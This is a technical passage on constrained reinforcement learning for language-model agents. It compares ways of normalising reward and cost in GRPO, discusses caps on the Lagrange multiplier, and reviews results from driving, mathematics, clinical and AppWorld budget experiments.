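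The division also makes the strength of the feedback loop depend on the harm rate. Suppose a single weight sets the harm rate through the logistic function, as in the augmented Lagrangian example. With groups of eight, the division multiplies the cost gradient by an average of 2.1 when harm is at 50% and 2.8 when it is at 5%. A dual step that the developer tuned early in training would then act about a third more strongly than expected near the limit. With very large groups, the factors would be 2 and 4.6. Leaving out the division, as Lamb and colleagues did, avoids this effect. A harmful and a harmless attempt with the same reward then always differ by exactly λ.

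### Constrained GRPO

Girgis and colleagues studied whether to divide by the standard deviation before or after combining reward and cost. A trainer can combine them into S = R − λC and then divide by the standard deviation of S, or standardise each separately and then combine them. Their method, Constrained GRPO, standardises them separately.

Their main theorem describes what goes wrong with the shared denominator. For one constraint and an ordinary multiplier, the policy gradient from one group is

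G(λ) = (N_R − λN_C)/σ_S

where N_R and N_C are the group's reward and cost gradients before the division, and σ_S is the standard deviation of S. The effect of raising λ is

∂G/∂λ = −N_C/σ_S + (N_R − λN_C)·Cov(S, C)/σ_S³

The first term is the intended extra pressure against cost. The second term arises because λ also changes the denominator. It rescales the whole gradient, including the parts from the reward and any other constraints.

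For instance, suppose four of eight attempts succeed and two do harm, including one of the successes. Doubling λ from 0.8 to 1.6 should double the weight on cost and leave the weight on reward unchanged. With the shared denominator, the weight on cost rises by only 42% and the weight on reward falls by 29%. The ratio of the two weights within this group is still λ, since the trainer divides both by the same number. The distortion arises between groups, because groups without harm keep their full reward gradient. As λ rises, training therefore puts less weight on success in the tasks where the agent does harm.

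A more serious problem appears when all attempts earn the same reward. S then varies only through λC, so its standard deviation is λ times that of C, and λ cancels out of the advantage. The table shows the advantage of one harmful attempt among eight with equal rewards.

| Method | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division | −0.009 | −0.70 | −7.0 |
| Separate standardisation | −0.026 | −2.12 | −21.2 |
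| Shared denominator | −2.65 | −2.65 | −2.65 |

With a shared denominator, lowering λ therefore does not relax the pressure in such groups unless λ reaches exactly zero.

This probably explains much of the grid-world results, since only reaching the goal earned a reward and many groups must have had equal rewards. Each update used eight groups of eight episodes, as in Lamb and colleagues' larger runs, but training lasted 8,000 updates. With the shared denominator, lava and low-battery violations quickly fell almost to zero and stayed there, although the learned multipliers were small. With separate standardisation, both rates rose towards their 1% limits, and results varied less across the five seeds. In a test with fixed weights, a lava weight of just 0.01 nearly eliminated lava visits under the shared denominator, while separate standardisation gave gradual control.

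The driving experiment used a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model with groups of 16. The constraints required it to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the correct direction, each in 99% of scenes. In the mathematics experiment, the reward favoured short answers and the constraints required correct answers and valid formatting. The required share of correct answers was 75%, 90% and 95% for the three model sizes. Girgis and colleagues also made the weights on reward and constraints sum to 1 in their own method.

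| Test | PPO with a critic | Shared denominator | Separate standardisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score, real scenes (0 to 1) | 0.737 | 0.743 | 0.774 |
| Driving score, synthetic scenes (0 to 1) | 0.536 | 0.436 | 0.516 |
| Correct answers, 1.5 billion parameters | 60.4% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| Correct answers, 3 billion parameters | 64.2% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| Correct answers, 7 billion parameters | 89.1% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

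Separate standardisation beat the shared denominator in every row. In the driving run with the shared denominator, the multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but compliance stayed below the target while the car's progress kept improving. With separate standardisation, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps. On real test scenes it reached 92.8%, compared with 88.7% for the shared denominator, both well short of 99%.

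The comparison with PPO is less clear. PPO had the best driving score on synthetic scenes and the fewest collisions in both sets, and it was marginally ahead with the largest mathematics model. It did much worse with the 3-billion-parameter model, averaging 753 tokens per answer, more than twice as many as the group methods. The critic may have been harder to train for that model. The mathematics models met their limits on the training problems, so the shortfalls arose on new problems, which don't affect the multiplier.

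Standardising reward and cost separately also introduces a distortion. Within a group, it makes the penalty for harm λσ_R/σ_C in units of reward, where σ_R and σ_C are the group's standard deviations of reward and cost. The penalty is 1.5λ with four successes and one harmful attempt, but 0.66λ with one success and four harmful attempts. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. Dual ascent can still find a λ that holds the average rate at the limit, but the agent may avoid harm on the wrong tasks and give up more success than necessary. The experiments compare two ways of dividing but do not include a version without division, which would avoid both distortions.

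### A clinical agent

The mathematics and driving models each produced a single answer, but in *GPAGENTBENCH-2K*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Constrained GRPO on a multi-turn agent that acts as a general practitioner. The agent has up to ten turns to question a simulated patient, order examinations and tests, and then treat the patient or refer them to a specialist. Two senior physicians checked the benchmark's 2,428 cases, which are based on real consultations.

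An episode's safety cost is 1 if the agent makes the wrong final choice, either missing a necessary referral or making an unnecessary one. The constraints limited this cost to zero and the average price of diagnostic tests to $100 per patient. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on 485 test cases.

| Measure | Before training | GRPO | Constrained GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed referrals | 89.6% | 83.6% | 82.1% |
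| Unnecessary referrals | 21.1% | 28.5% | 26.1% |
| Correct diagnoses | 40.4% | 48.5% | 52.2% |
| Average price of tests | $445 | $438 | $435 |

Constrained GRPO did better than ordinary GRPO on every measure, but the safety differences are tiny. Of the 201 test patients who needed a referral, constrained GRPO missed 165 (82.1%) and ordinary GRPO missed 168 (83.6%). Each percentage has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the three-patient difference could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues describe the remaining failure rate as far from clinically acceptable.

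Group cancellation may explain part of the weak effect. If every referral had the same 89.6% chance of being missed, 42% of groups of eight would contain only missed referrals and provide no safety gradient. The share would be higher if some cases were especially hard. But cancellation cannot explain why the agent still spent more than four times its limit on tests, because test spending differs between attempts and nearly every group therefore provides a gradient for it. The overspending may have persisted because the dual step was too small or the run too short.

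The experiment is also a weak test of whether λ settles. With a limit of zero, the excess can never be negative, so the safety multiplier could only rise until it reached its cap of 6. The published training curves show total return but not the multipliers. A limit the agent could realistically reach, such as 40% wrong decisions, would have tested the feedback loop better.

### Choosing an estimator

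For λ, the trainer should use the totals of all completed episodes, whichever estimator the policy step uses.

For the policy step, a cost value head is most useful when harm comes from identifiable actions in long episodes and the run includes many hundreds of violations. It also suits a developer who wants each batch to cover as many tasks as possible. The head should make one prediction per turn and bootstrap only lightly at first, since its early predictions will be poor.

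A group comparison is the better starting point when a judge scores only the finished episode, when memory is limited, or when the run will contain too few violations to train a cost value head. The developer should leave out the division by the standard deviation or, if the training software requires it, should standardise reward and cost separately. Group comparisons work best on tasks where the agent causes harm in only some attempts. With eight attempts per group, 93% of groups contain both harmful and harmless attempts if the task's harm rate is 28%, but only 34% do if it is 5%.

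The reward and cost estimators don't have to match. With few episodes per update, a developer could use a critic for reward, where the evidence for one is strongest, and calculate each episode's cost advantage by subtracting the average cost of recent batches from the episode's cost. This cost estimate doesn't assign credit to individual steps, but it needs no cost head and no repeated attempts at the same task.

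At a 1% limit, violations are so rare that a batch provides little training signal for either a value head or a group comparison. The developer could sample risky tasks more often for the policy step, as long as the cost estimate used to update λ still gives each task its normal weight. Calibrated probabilities of harm would also help.

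## Caps on the multiplier, with a test on coding agents

Dual ascent puts no ceiling on λ, even when the trainer estimates cost accurately. A long run of violations can push λ so high that task success has almost no effect on the policy update, and λ may then take a long time to come down. Developers respond by capping λ, dividing the training objective by 1 + λ, scaling the weights on reward and cost so that they add up to 1, or updating the logarithm of λ. Of these, only the cap limits how much reward the agent will give up to avoid a unit of cost.

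### Bounds on the size of the step

Dividing by 1 + λ gives the reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), so neither weight can exceed 1. At λ = 9 the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, and one harmful episode still cancels out nine finished tasks, as it would without the division. The division changes only the size of the policy step, not the best policy. The sample code in the documentation of Safe Policy Optimization, a library of constrained-training algorithms, divides the combined advantage this way.

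Adam already rescales the policy's gradients by their recent size, so the division matters mainly when λ changes quickly or when the loss has other terms. Safe RLHF has two such terms. Dai and colleagues also train the model on ordinary instruction-following examples and leave that part of the loss undivided, so a growing cost term would otherwise drown it out. They also charge the KL penalty twice, once against the reward and once as a cost. If K is the KL term and β its weight, then before PPO's clipping the combined signal is

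[(R − βK) − λ(C + βK)]/(1 + λ) = (R − λC)/(1 + λ) − βK

The KL penalty therefore keeps the same weight at every λ. If it were subtracted only from the reward, the division would weaken it whenever λ was high, which is when the loop most needs damping.

Girgis and colleagues use a softmax. The reward and each constraint have a stored number z, and each one's weight is e^z divided by the sum of all the e^z. With a single constraint, this is the same as dividing by 1 + λ, with λ equal to e^(z_C − z_R), so λ again has no upper limit. With several constraints, raising one weight lowers all the others. Suppose the office agent has limits on harm, spending and privacy, and the reward and the three limits each start with a weight of 0.25. If the weight on harm rises to 0.75, the other three fall to about 0.083, a third of their earlier value.

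The weight shifted this way in the driving experiment. After about 2,500 steps, the agent was staying on the drivable area well enough but colliding more often, and the collision multiplier rose sharply. However, the agent can still violate a constraint that has the dominant weight, as it did with the drivable-area constraint in the run with the shared denominator.

A softmax can also make a dominant weight slow to fall. If the trainer passes the update through the softmax, each step on a weight w is multiplied by w(1 − w), which is 0.25 at w = 0.5 but 0.0099 at w = 0.99.

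Updating the logarithm keeps λ above zero but doesn't limit how large it can get. Dai and colleagues add αλg to ln λ, which subtracts about αg from 1/λ at each update. Steady violation therefore lowers 1/λ at a roughly constant rate, and λ explodes as 1/λ nears zero. Suppose the office agent does harm in every episode under a 5% limit, with α = 0.1 and λ starting at 1. λ passes 5 after ten updates and 15,000 after thirteen. If the agent does no harm, 1/λ rises by only 0.005 per update, so λ takes about 40 updates to fall from 5 to 2.5 and about 200 to fall from 1 to 0.5.

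A rule like this needs a cap, but the appendix to Safe RLHF does not list one. It gives starting values for λ of 1, 0.5 and 1 in the three rounds, and learning rates of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04. It mentions a moving average of the cost without giving its length. The training script in the released code caps λ at 5, starts updating it immediately and averages the cost over 128 episodes. But the script also sets the learning rate of λ to 0.1, ten times the value for the first published round, so the published runs may not have used its other settings either. In an agent run with 64 episodes per update, a window of 128 would cover two batches, and the costs in it would be half an update old on average.

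### Why the stored multiplier needs the cap

A hard cap adds one operation to dual ascent:

λ ← min(λ_max, max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_C − d)))

A trainer could instead let the stored λ grow freely and apply the smaller of λ and λ_max in the policy step. The two versions behave similarly while λ is rising but very differently afterwards.

In the frictionless spending model, the correct multiplier λ is 0.5, and without a cap, spending swings 50 cents either side of its limit. If the stored λ is capped at 0.75, spending returns to the limit at about update 38, λ starts to fall immediately, and later swings are only 25 cents. If the cap applies only in the policy step, the stored λ has reached 1.12 by update 38. The agent then trains at 0.75 for another 17 updates while its spending keeps falling, and it ends up 50 cents under the limit, as it would with no cap.

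Lamb and colleagues cap the stored multiplier so that it can fall as soon as overspending drops below its limit. With PID control, the running sum winds up, so the developer should cap the sum as well as the final λ.

The table shows what different caps on the stored multiplier do in the same model.

| Cap | Spending first back at its limit | Later behaviour | Excess at update 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
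| None | Update 31 | Swings of 50 cents | −$0.27 |
| 0.75 | Update 38 | Swings of 25 cents | −$0.24 |
| 0.6 | Update 67 | Swings of 10 cents | $0.08 |
| 0.5 | Never | Stays 50 cents over | $0.50 |
| 0.4 | Never | Rises by 1 cent per update | $1.55 |

A cap slightly above the multiplier's correct value nearly removes the oscillation, though the agent takes much longer to get back to its limit. With a cap below the correct value, the agent never meets the limit, however long it trains. The careful-or-fast agent, whose correct multiplier value is 0.8, would always work fast under a cap of 0.75 and do harm in 12.5% of episodes instead of 5%.

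The developer does not know the correct value of λ in advance, so choosing a cap from this table would require a trial run. If λ stays at its cap for many updates, either the cap is too low or no policy can satisfy the limit, which can happen when a cost model produces too many false alarms.

### A cap based on ranking answers

In *LACONIC*, Liu and colleagues choose the cap by asking how high λ can go before a short wrong answer scores better than a long correct one. They do not estimate the correct value of λ.

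Let B be the limit on average tokens, L the length of an answer and L_max the length at which training cuts answers off. The cost of an answer is

c = max(0, (L − B)/B)

A wrong answer within the limit scores 0. A correct answer of length L > B scores 1 − λ(L − B)/B, which is above zero if

λ < B/(L − B)

The right-hand side is smallest for the longest possible answer, which gives the cap

Λ = B/(L_max − B)

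Λ is 1 with a limit of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, and one third with a limit of 1,000 and the same maximum. When the multiplier is at its cap, a correct answer of L tokens loses the fraction (L − B)/(L_max − B) of its reward. Under the 2,000-token limit, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens therefore scores 0.5, and one of 4,000 tokens scores the same as a short wrong answer.

The zero in the cost formula matters as much as the cap, because it prevents the collapse to very short answers that the linear cost, (L − B)/B, can cause. When Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen mathematics model on the linear cost with a limit of 550 tokens, its accuracy fell from 40% to 8% and its answers shrank to fewer than 10 tokens. λ falls only slowly when answers are that short. At a dual step of 0.002, a value they tested on another model, λ would take at least 50 updates to fall from 0.1 to zero.

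The Qwen model recovered later in training. After 350 updates it reached 37.2% accuracy under either cost, with 576 tokens per answer under the linear cost and 566 under the clipped cost. A second model, DeepScaleR, did not recover. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, it ended at 47.4% accuracy and 3,281 tokens per answer under the linear cost, and at 48.3% and 2,119 under the clipped cost.

Clipping the cost can lower accuracy in theory, because the policy trains on one cost while λ responds to another. Liu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of their method, the loss of accuracy is at most λ times the average clipped cost of the best policy within the limit. With their cap on λ, this bound is never more than B/L_max. For a limit B of 2,000 and a maximum L_max of 4,000, the bound is 50 percentage points, which guarantees very little. Their convergence proof also assumes that some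 value of λ at or below the cap is enough to meet the limit, which may not hold when λ is capped.

The experimental results are much better than the bound. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, DeepScaleR's average accuracy fell from 51.06% to 50.28%, and it used 52% fewer tokens. Ordinary GRPO with the same maximum length reached 48.40% and used 33% fewer tokens, so the limit did not hurt accuracy compared with training without one. Accuracy changed more on some benchmarks. It fell from 38.8% to 34.8% on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, and rose from 27.6% to 31.8% on Minerva.

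The gains were smaller on a larger model. Qwen3-8B, trained for 150 updates with a limit of 1,000 tokens, reached 52.2% and used 46% fewer tokens than ordinary GRPO, which reached 55.0%.

Liu and colleagues also varied the multiplier's settings on DeepScaleR:

| Multiplier | Token limit | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, η = 0.001, cap 0.3 | 1,500 | 47.6% | 2,055 |
| Learned, η = 0.002, cap 0.3 | 1,500 | 48.3% | 2,119 |
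| Learned, η = 0.01, cap 0.3 | 1,500 | 48.2% | 2,123 |
| Learned, η = 0.01, cap 0.15 | 1,500 | 48.2% | 2,106 |
| Learned | 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |
| Constant 0.001 | 1,000 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
| Constant 0.01 | 1,000 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| Constant 0.05 | 1,000 | 41.5% | 1,528 |

Changing the dual step tenfold or halving the cap made little difference. Both caps are well below the 0.6 that the formula gives for a limit of 1,500. A correct answer of the maximum length would still score at least 0.5 under the higher cap and 0.75 under the lower one. The similar results would make sense if λ settled below both caps, so that they only limited its initial rise. Constant multipliers did much worse. The only one that shortened answers as much as the learned multiplier lost more than five points of accuracy.

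In every row, the average length on the benchmarks is above the limit. Training kept the average near the limit on the training problems, which had a maximum of 4,000 tokens, but the benchmarks included harder problems and allowed 32,000. A developer who needs an average of 1,500 tokens in use would have to train with a limit below 1,500.

### Agents with six budgets

Lamb and colleagues applied the same ranking argument to agents. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to do everyday digital chores in simulated apps. They trained separate agents for budgets on turns, tool calls and generated tokens. They also trained agents on BabyAI, a grid world described in text.

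Each agent trained with six budgets. On AppWorld, Lamb and colleagues set these at the 1st, 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of what an agent trained only for success would use. That agent would therefore exceed the tightest budget on nearly every attempt and the loosest on about one in ten. For the larger model, the turn budgets were 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29. The agents trained with budgets saw their total and remaining budget at every turn.

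Lamb and colleagues gave each budget its own multiplier, which started at zero and followed dual ascent on the unsmoothed overspend rate, with a limit of 5%. They used these multipliers in two of the ten rewards they compared. The Rate reward subtracts the multiplier whenever an episode overspends. The Dual reward also subtracts a penalty equal to half the fraction by which the agent overspends, up to 0.5.

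The multiplier is capped at 1 for Rate and 0.5 for Dual, so that a success that goes over budget never scores below a failure within budget. The table shows the scores for an agent with a 10-turn budget once the multiplier has reached its cap. Gate and Gate-Neg are fixed rewards without a multiplier.

| Reward | Success in 10 turns | Success in 15 | Success in 20 | Failure in 10 | Failure in 15 |
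|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Rate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Dual | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |

At its cap, Rate differs from Gate only in how it scores failures that overspend, but their results differed widely. Mean regret is how many percentage points a reward's rate of success within budget falls below the best reward's, averaged across budgets.

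| Reward | Mean regret | Share of budgets within 2 points of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Dual | 2.92 | 38.8% |
| Gate | 3.33 | 39.8% |
| Gate-Neg | 6.00 | 26.0% |
| Rate | 7.46 | 26.0% |
| Size penalty alone | 14.01 | 6.5% |

Dual combines a multiplier penalty with a size penalty, each of which did badly alone. The combination probably works better because each penalty handles cases the other misses. When every attempt in a group exceeds the budget, the multiplier penalty cancels out, but the size penalty still favours the smallest overruns. The size penalty alone hardly discourages small overruns. An agent that takes 11 turns on a budget of 10 loses only 0.05, and the penalty doesn't adjust even if this happens all the time.

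Gate-Neg scores a failure within budget higher than any success that overspends, an ordering that the caps on Rate and Dual rule out. Its agents generally kept to their budgets most often, but they finished fewer tasks within budget than Gate's agents did. Cutting episodes off at the budget during training also worked poorly, with a regret of 7.56, perhaps because the agent never saw what happened after it overspent.

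The evidence that Dual is better than Gate is weak. Their regrets differ by 0.41 points, and the comparison has no confidence intervals. On AppWorld's main test set, each success rate comes from 672 attempts at 168 tasks, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of at least 1.9 points. Most comparisons used a single training seed. When Lamb and colleagues retrained the larger model under the size penalty alone with two more seeds, success at medium turn budgets differed by around ten points between seeds. A developer who only wants success within budget could reasonably choose Gate, which has no feedback loop to tune. But Gate is not designed to reach a particular overspend rate, and it gives the agent no reason to stay within budget on a task it will fail.

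The agents did learn to plan around their budgets. The larger model trained on Dual made about 1.9 tool calls per turn when it had 10 turns and 1.5 to 1.6 when it had 32. The version trained only for success made about one call per turn whatever its budget.

The paper shows no multiplier curves, so it is unclear whether the multipliers settled, oscillated or stayed at their caps. The training used no KL penalty or entropy bonus, either of which might have damped any oscillation. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that capped multipliers do not guarantee the 5% rate, and that a strict budget still needs a cutoff when the agent is in use.

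### The slow fall of the price under a low limit

The published settings do show how fast the prices could move. The figures below are arithmetic from those settings, not measurements from the runs.

The overspend rate lies between 0 and 1, so one update can raise the multiplier by up to η(1 − d) but lower it by at most ηd. With a limit of d = 5%, the largest possible increase is 19 times the largest possible decrease.

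For the 9-billion-parameter model, the multiplier had an effective step of 0.06. If every episode at some budget exceeds it, that budget's multiplier rises by 0.06 × 0.95 = 0.057 per update and goes from zero to Dual's cap of 0.5 in 9 updates. If no episode exceeds the budget, the multiplier falls by 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.003 per update and takes 167 updates to return from the cap to zero.

For each budget, only the updates that include it count. Each update of the larger model drew one of six budgets at random for each of eight tasks, so the chance that an update missed a particular budget was (5/6)^8, or 23%. On average, a budget appeared in about 92 of the 120 updates.

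| Model | Reward | Updates from zero to the cap | Updates from the cap to zero | Updates that include a given budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | Dual, cap 0.5 | 9 | 167 | 92 of 120 |
| 9 billion parameters | Rate, cap 1 | 18 | 334 | 92 of 120 |
| 4 billion parameters | Dual, cap 0.5 | 3 | 42 | Nearly all of 80 |
| 4 billion parameters | Rate, cap 1 | 5 | 84 | Nearly all of 80 |

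Suppose the larger model overspends its tightest budget in every episode until Dual's multiplier reaches its cap, which takes 9 updates, and then never overspends again. Over the 83 remaining updates that include this budget, the multiplier falls only to about 0.25. The agent would finish training under a substantial penalty for overspending, long after it had stopped. The smaller model's multiplier has a step size four times as large, so it could return to zero about halfway through the run.

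Small samples make this worse. When a budget appears in an update of the larger model, it usually applies to only one or two tasks. If it applies to a single difficult task and all eight attempts exceed it, its multiplier rises by 0.057. Undoing that rise takes 19 updates in which the budget appears and no attempt exceeds it. That is about 25 updates of training, since the budget is missing from a quarter of them.

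The asymmetry does not bias the multiplier λ when the agent is exactly at its limit. At a 5% limit, for example, one overspending episode in twenty raises λ as much as the other nineteen lower it. The asymmetry becomes a problem after λ overshoots, and how much of a problem depends on how far the limit is from the middle of the cost's range. The token limits of Liu and colleagues barely have this problem. With a limit of 1,500 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the relative excess runs from almost −1 to 1.67, so λ can fall more than half as fast as it rises. At a 1% limit on overspending, by contrast, the larger model's λ would need more than 800 updates to fall from 0.5 to zero.

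A cap limits how far the multiplier has to fall after it overshoots. If the office agent's correct multiplier is 0.8 and η = 0.1, a multiplier that has reached 1.5 needs at least 140 updates to come back down, and a cap of 1 reduces that minimum to 40. A larger dual step also makes the multiplier fall faster but adds noise, and a proportional term lowers the multiplier as soon as violations stop.

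Using a larger step only for falls in λ changes the harm rate at which the agent settles. If the developer doubled the downward step, batches that happened to contain little harm would lower λ too much. With 64 independent episodes per batch and a 5% limit, λ would then hold steady only at a harm rate of about 5.8%.

### Exact counts and learned costs

*LACONIC* and the AppWorld experiments both measure cost by counting tokens or turns, and these counts are accurate however the agent words its actions. The AppWorld agents could also see their remaining budget after every turn, whereas an office agent gets no running total of the harm it has done. At the tight budgets, going over the limit was also common at first, which gave the policy step plenty of examples to learn from. The experiments therefore test the cap against sampling noise but cannot show how it would work with a judge that misses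 some harm and flags some harmless behaviour.

False alarms would do more harm because the multiplier falls slowly. At a 5% limit, one wrongly flagged episode raises λ as much as nineteen unflagged episodes lower it. The cap would limit the damage. At λ = 8, a harmless success that the judge wrongly flags scores −7, so training strongly discourages whatever the agent did. With a cap of 1, it scores 0, the same as a harmless failure.

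The same cap would also protect successes that were harmful. Protecting successes is reasonable when the constraint is a budget, since a task finished in 11 turns instead of 10 is usually still useful. But a developer may well prefer an agent that fails a task to one that finishes it by mailing private data to a stranger, and would then have to let λ rise above 1.

An operator can also enforce a budget directly, by stopping the agent at turn 10 whatever multiplier it trained under. Harm has no equivalent safeguard, because the operator would have to recognise a harmful email before the agent sent it, which requires a judge that may make the same mistakes as the one used in training.
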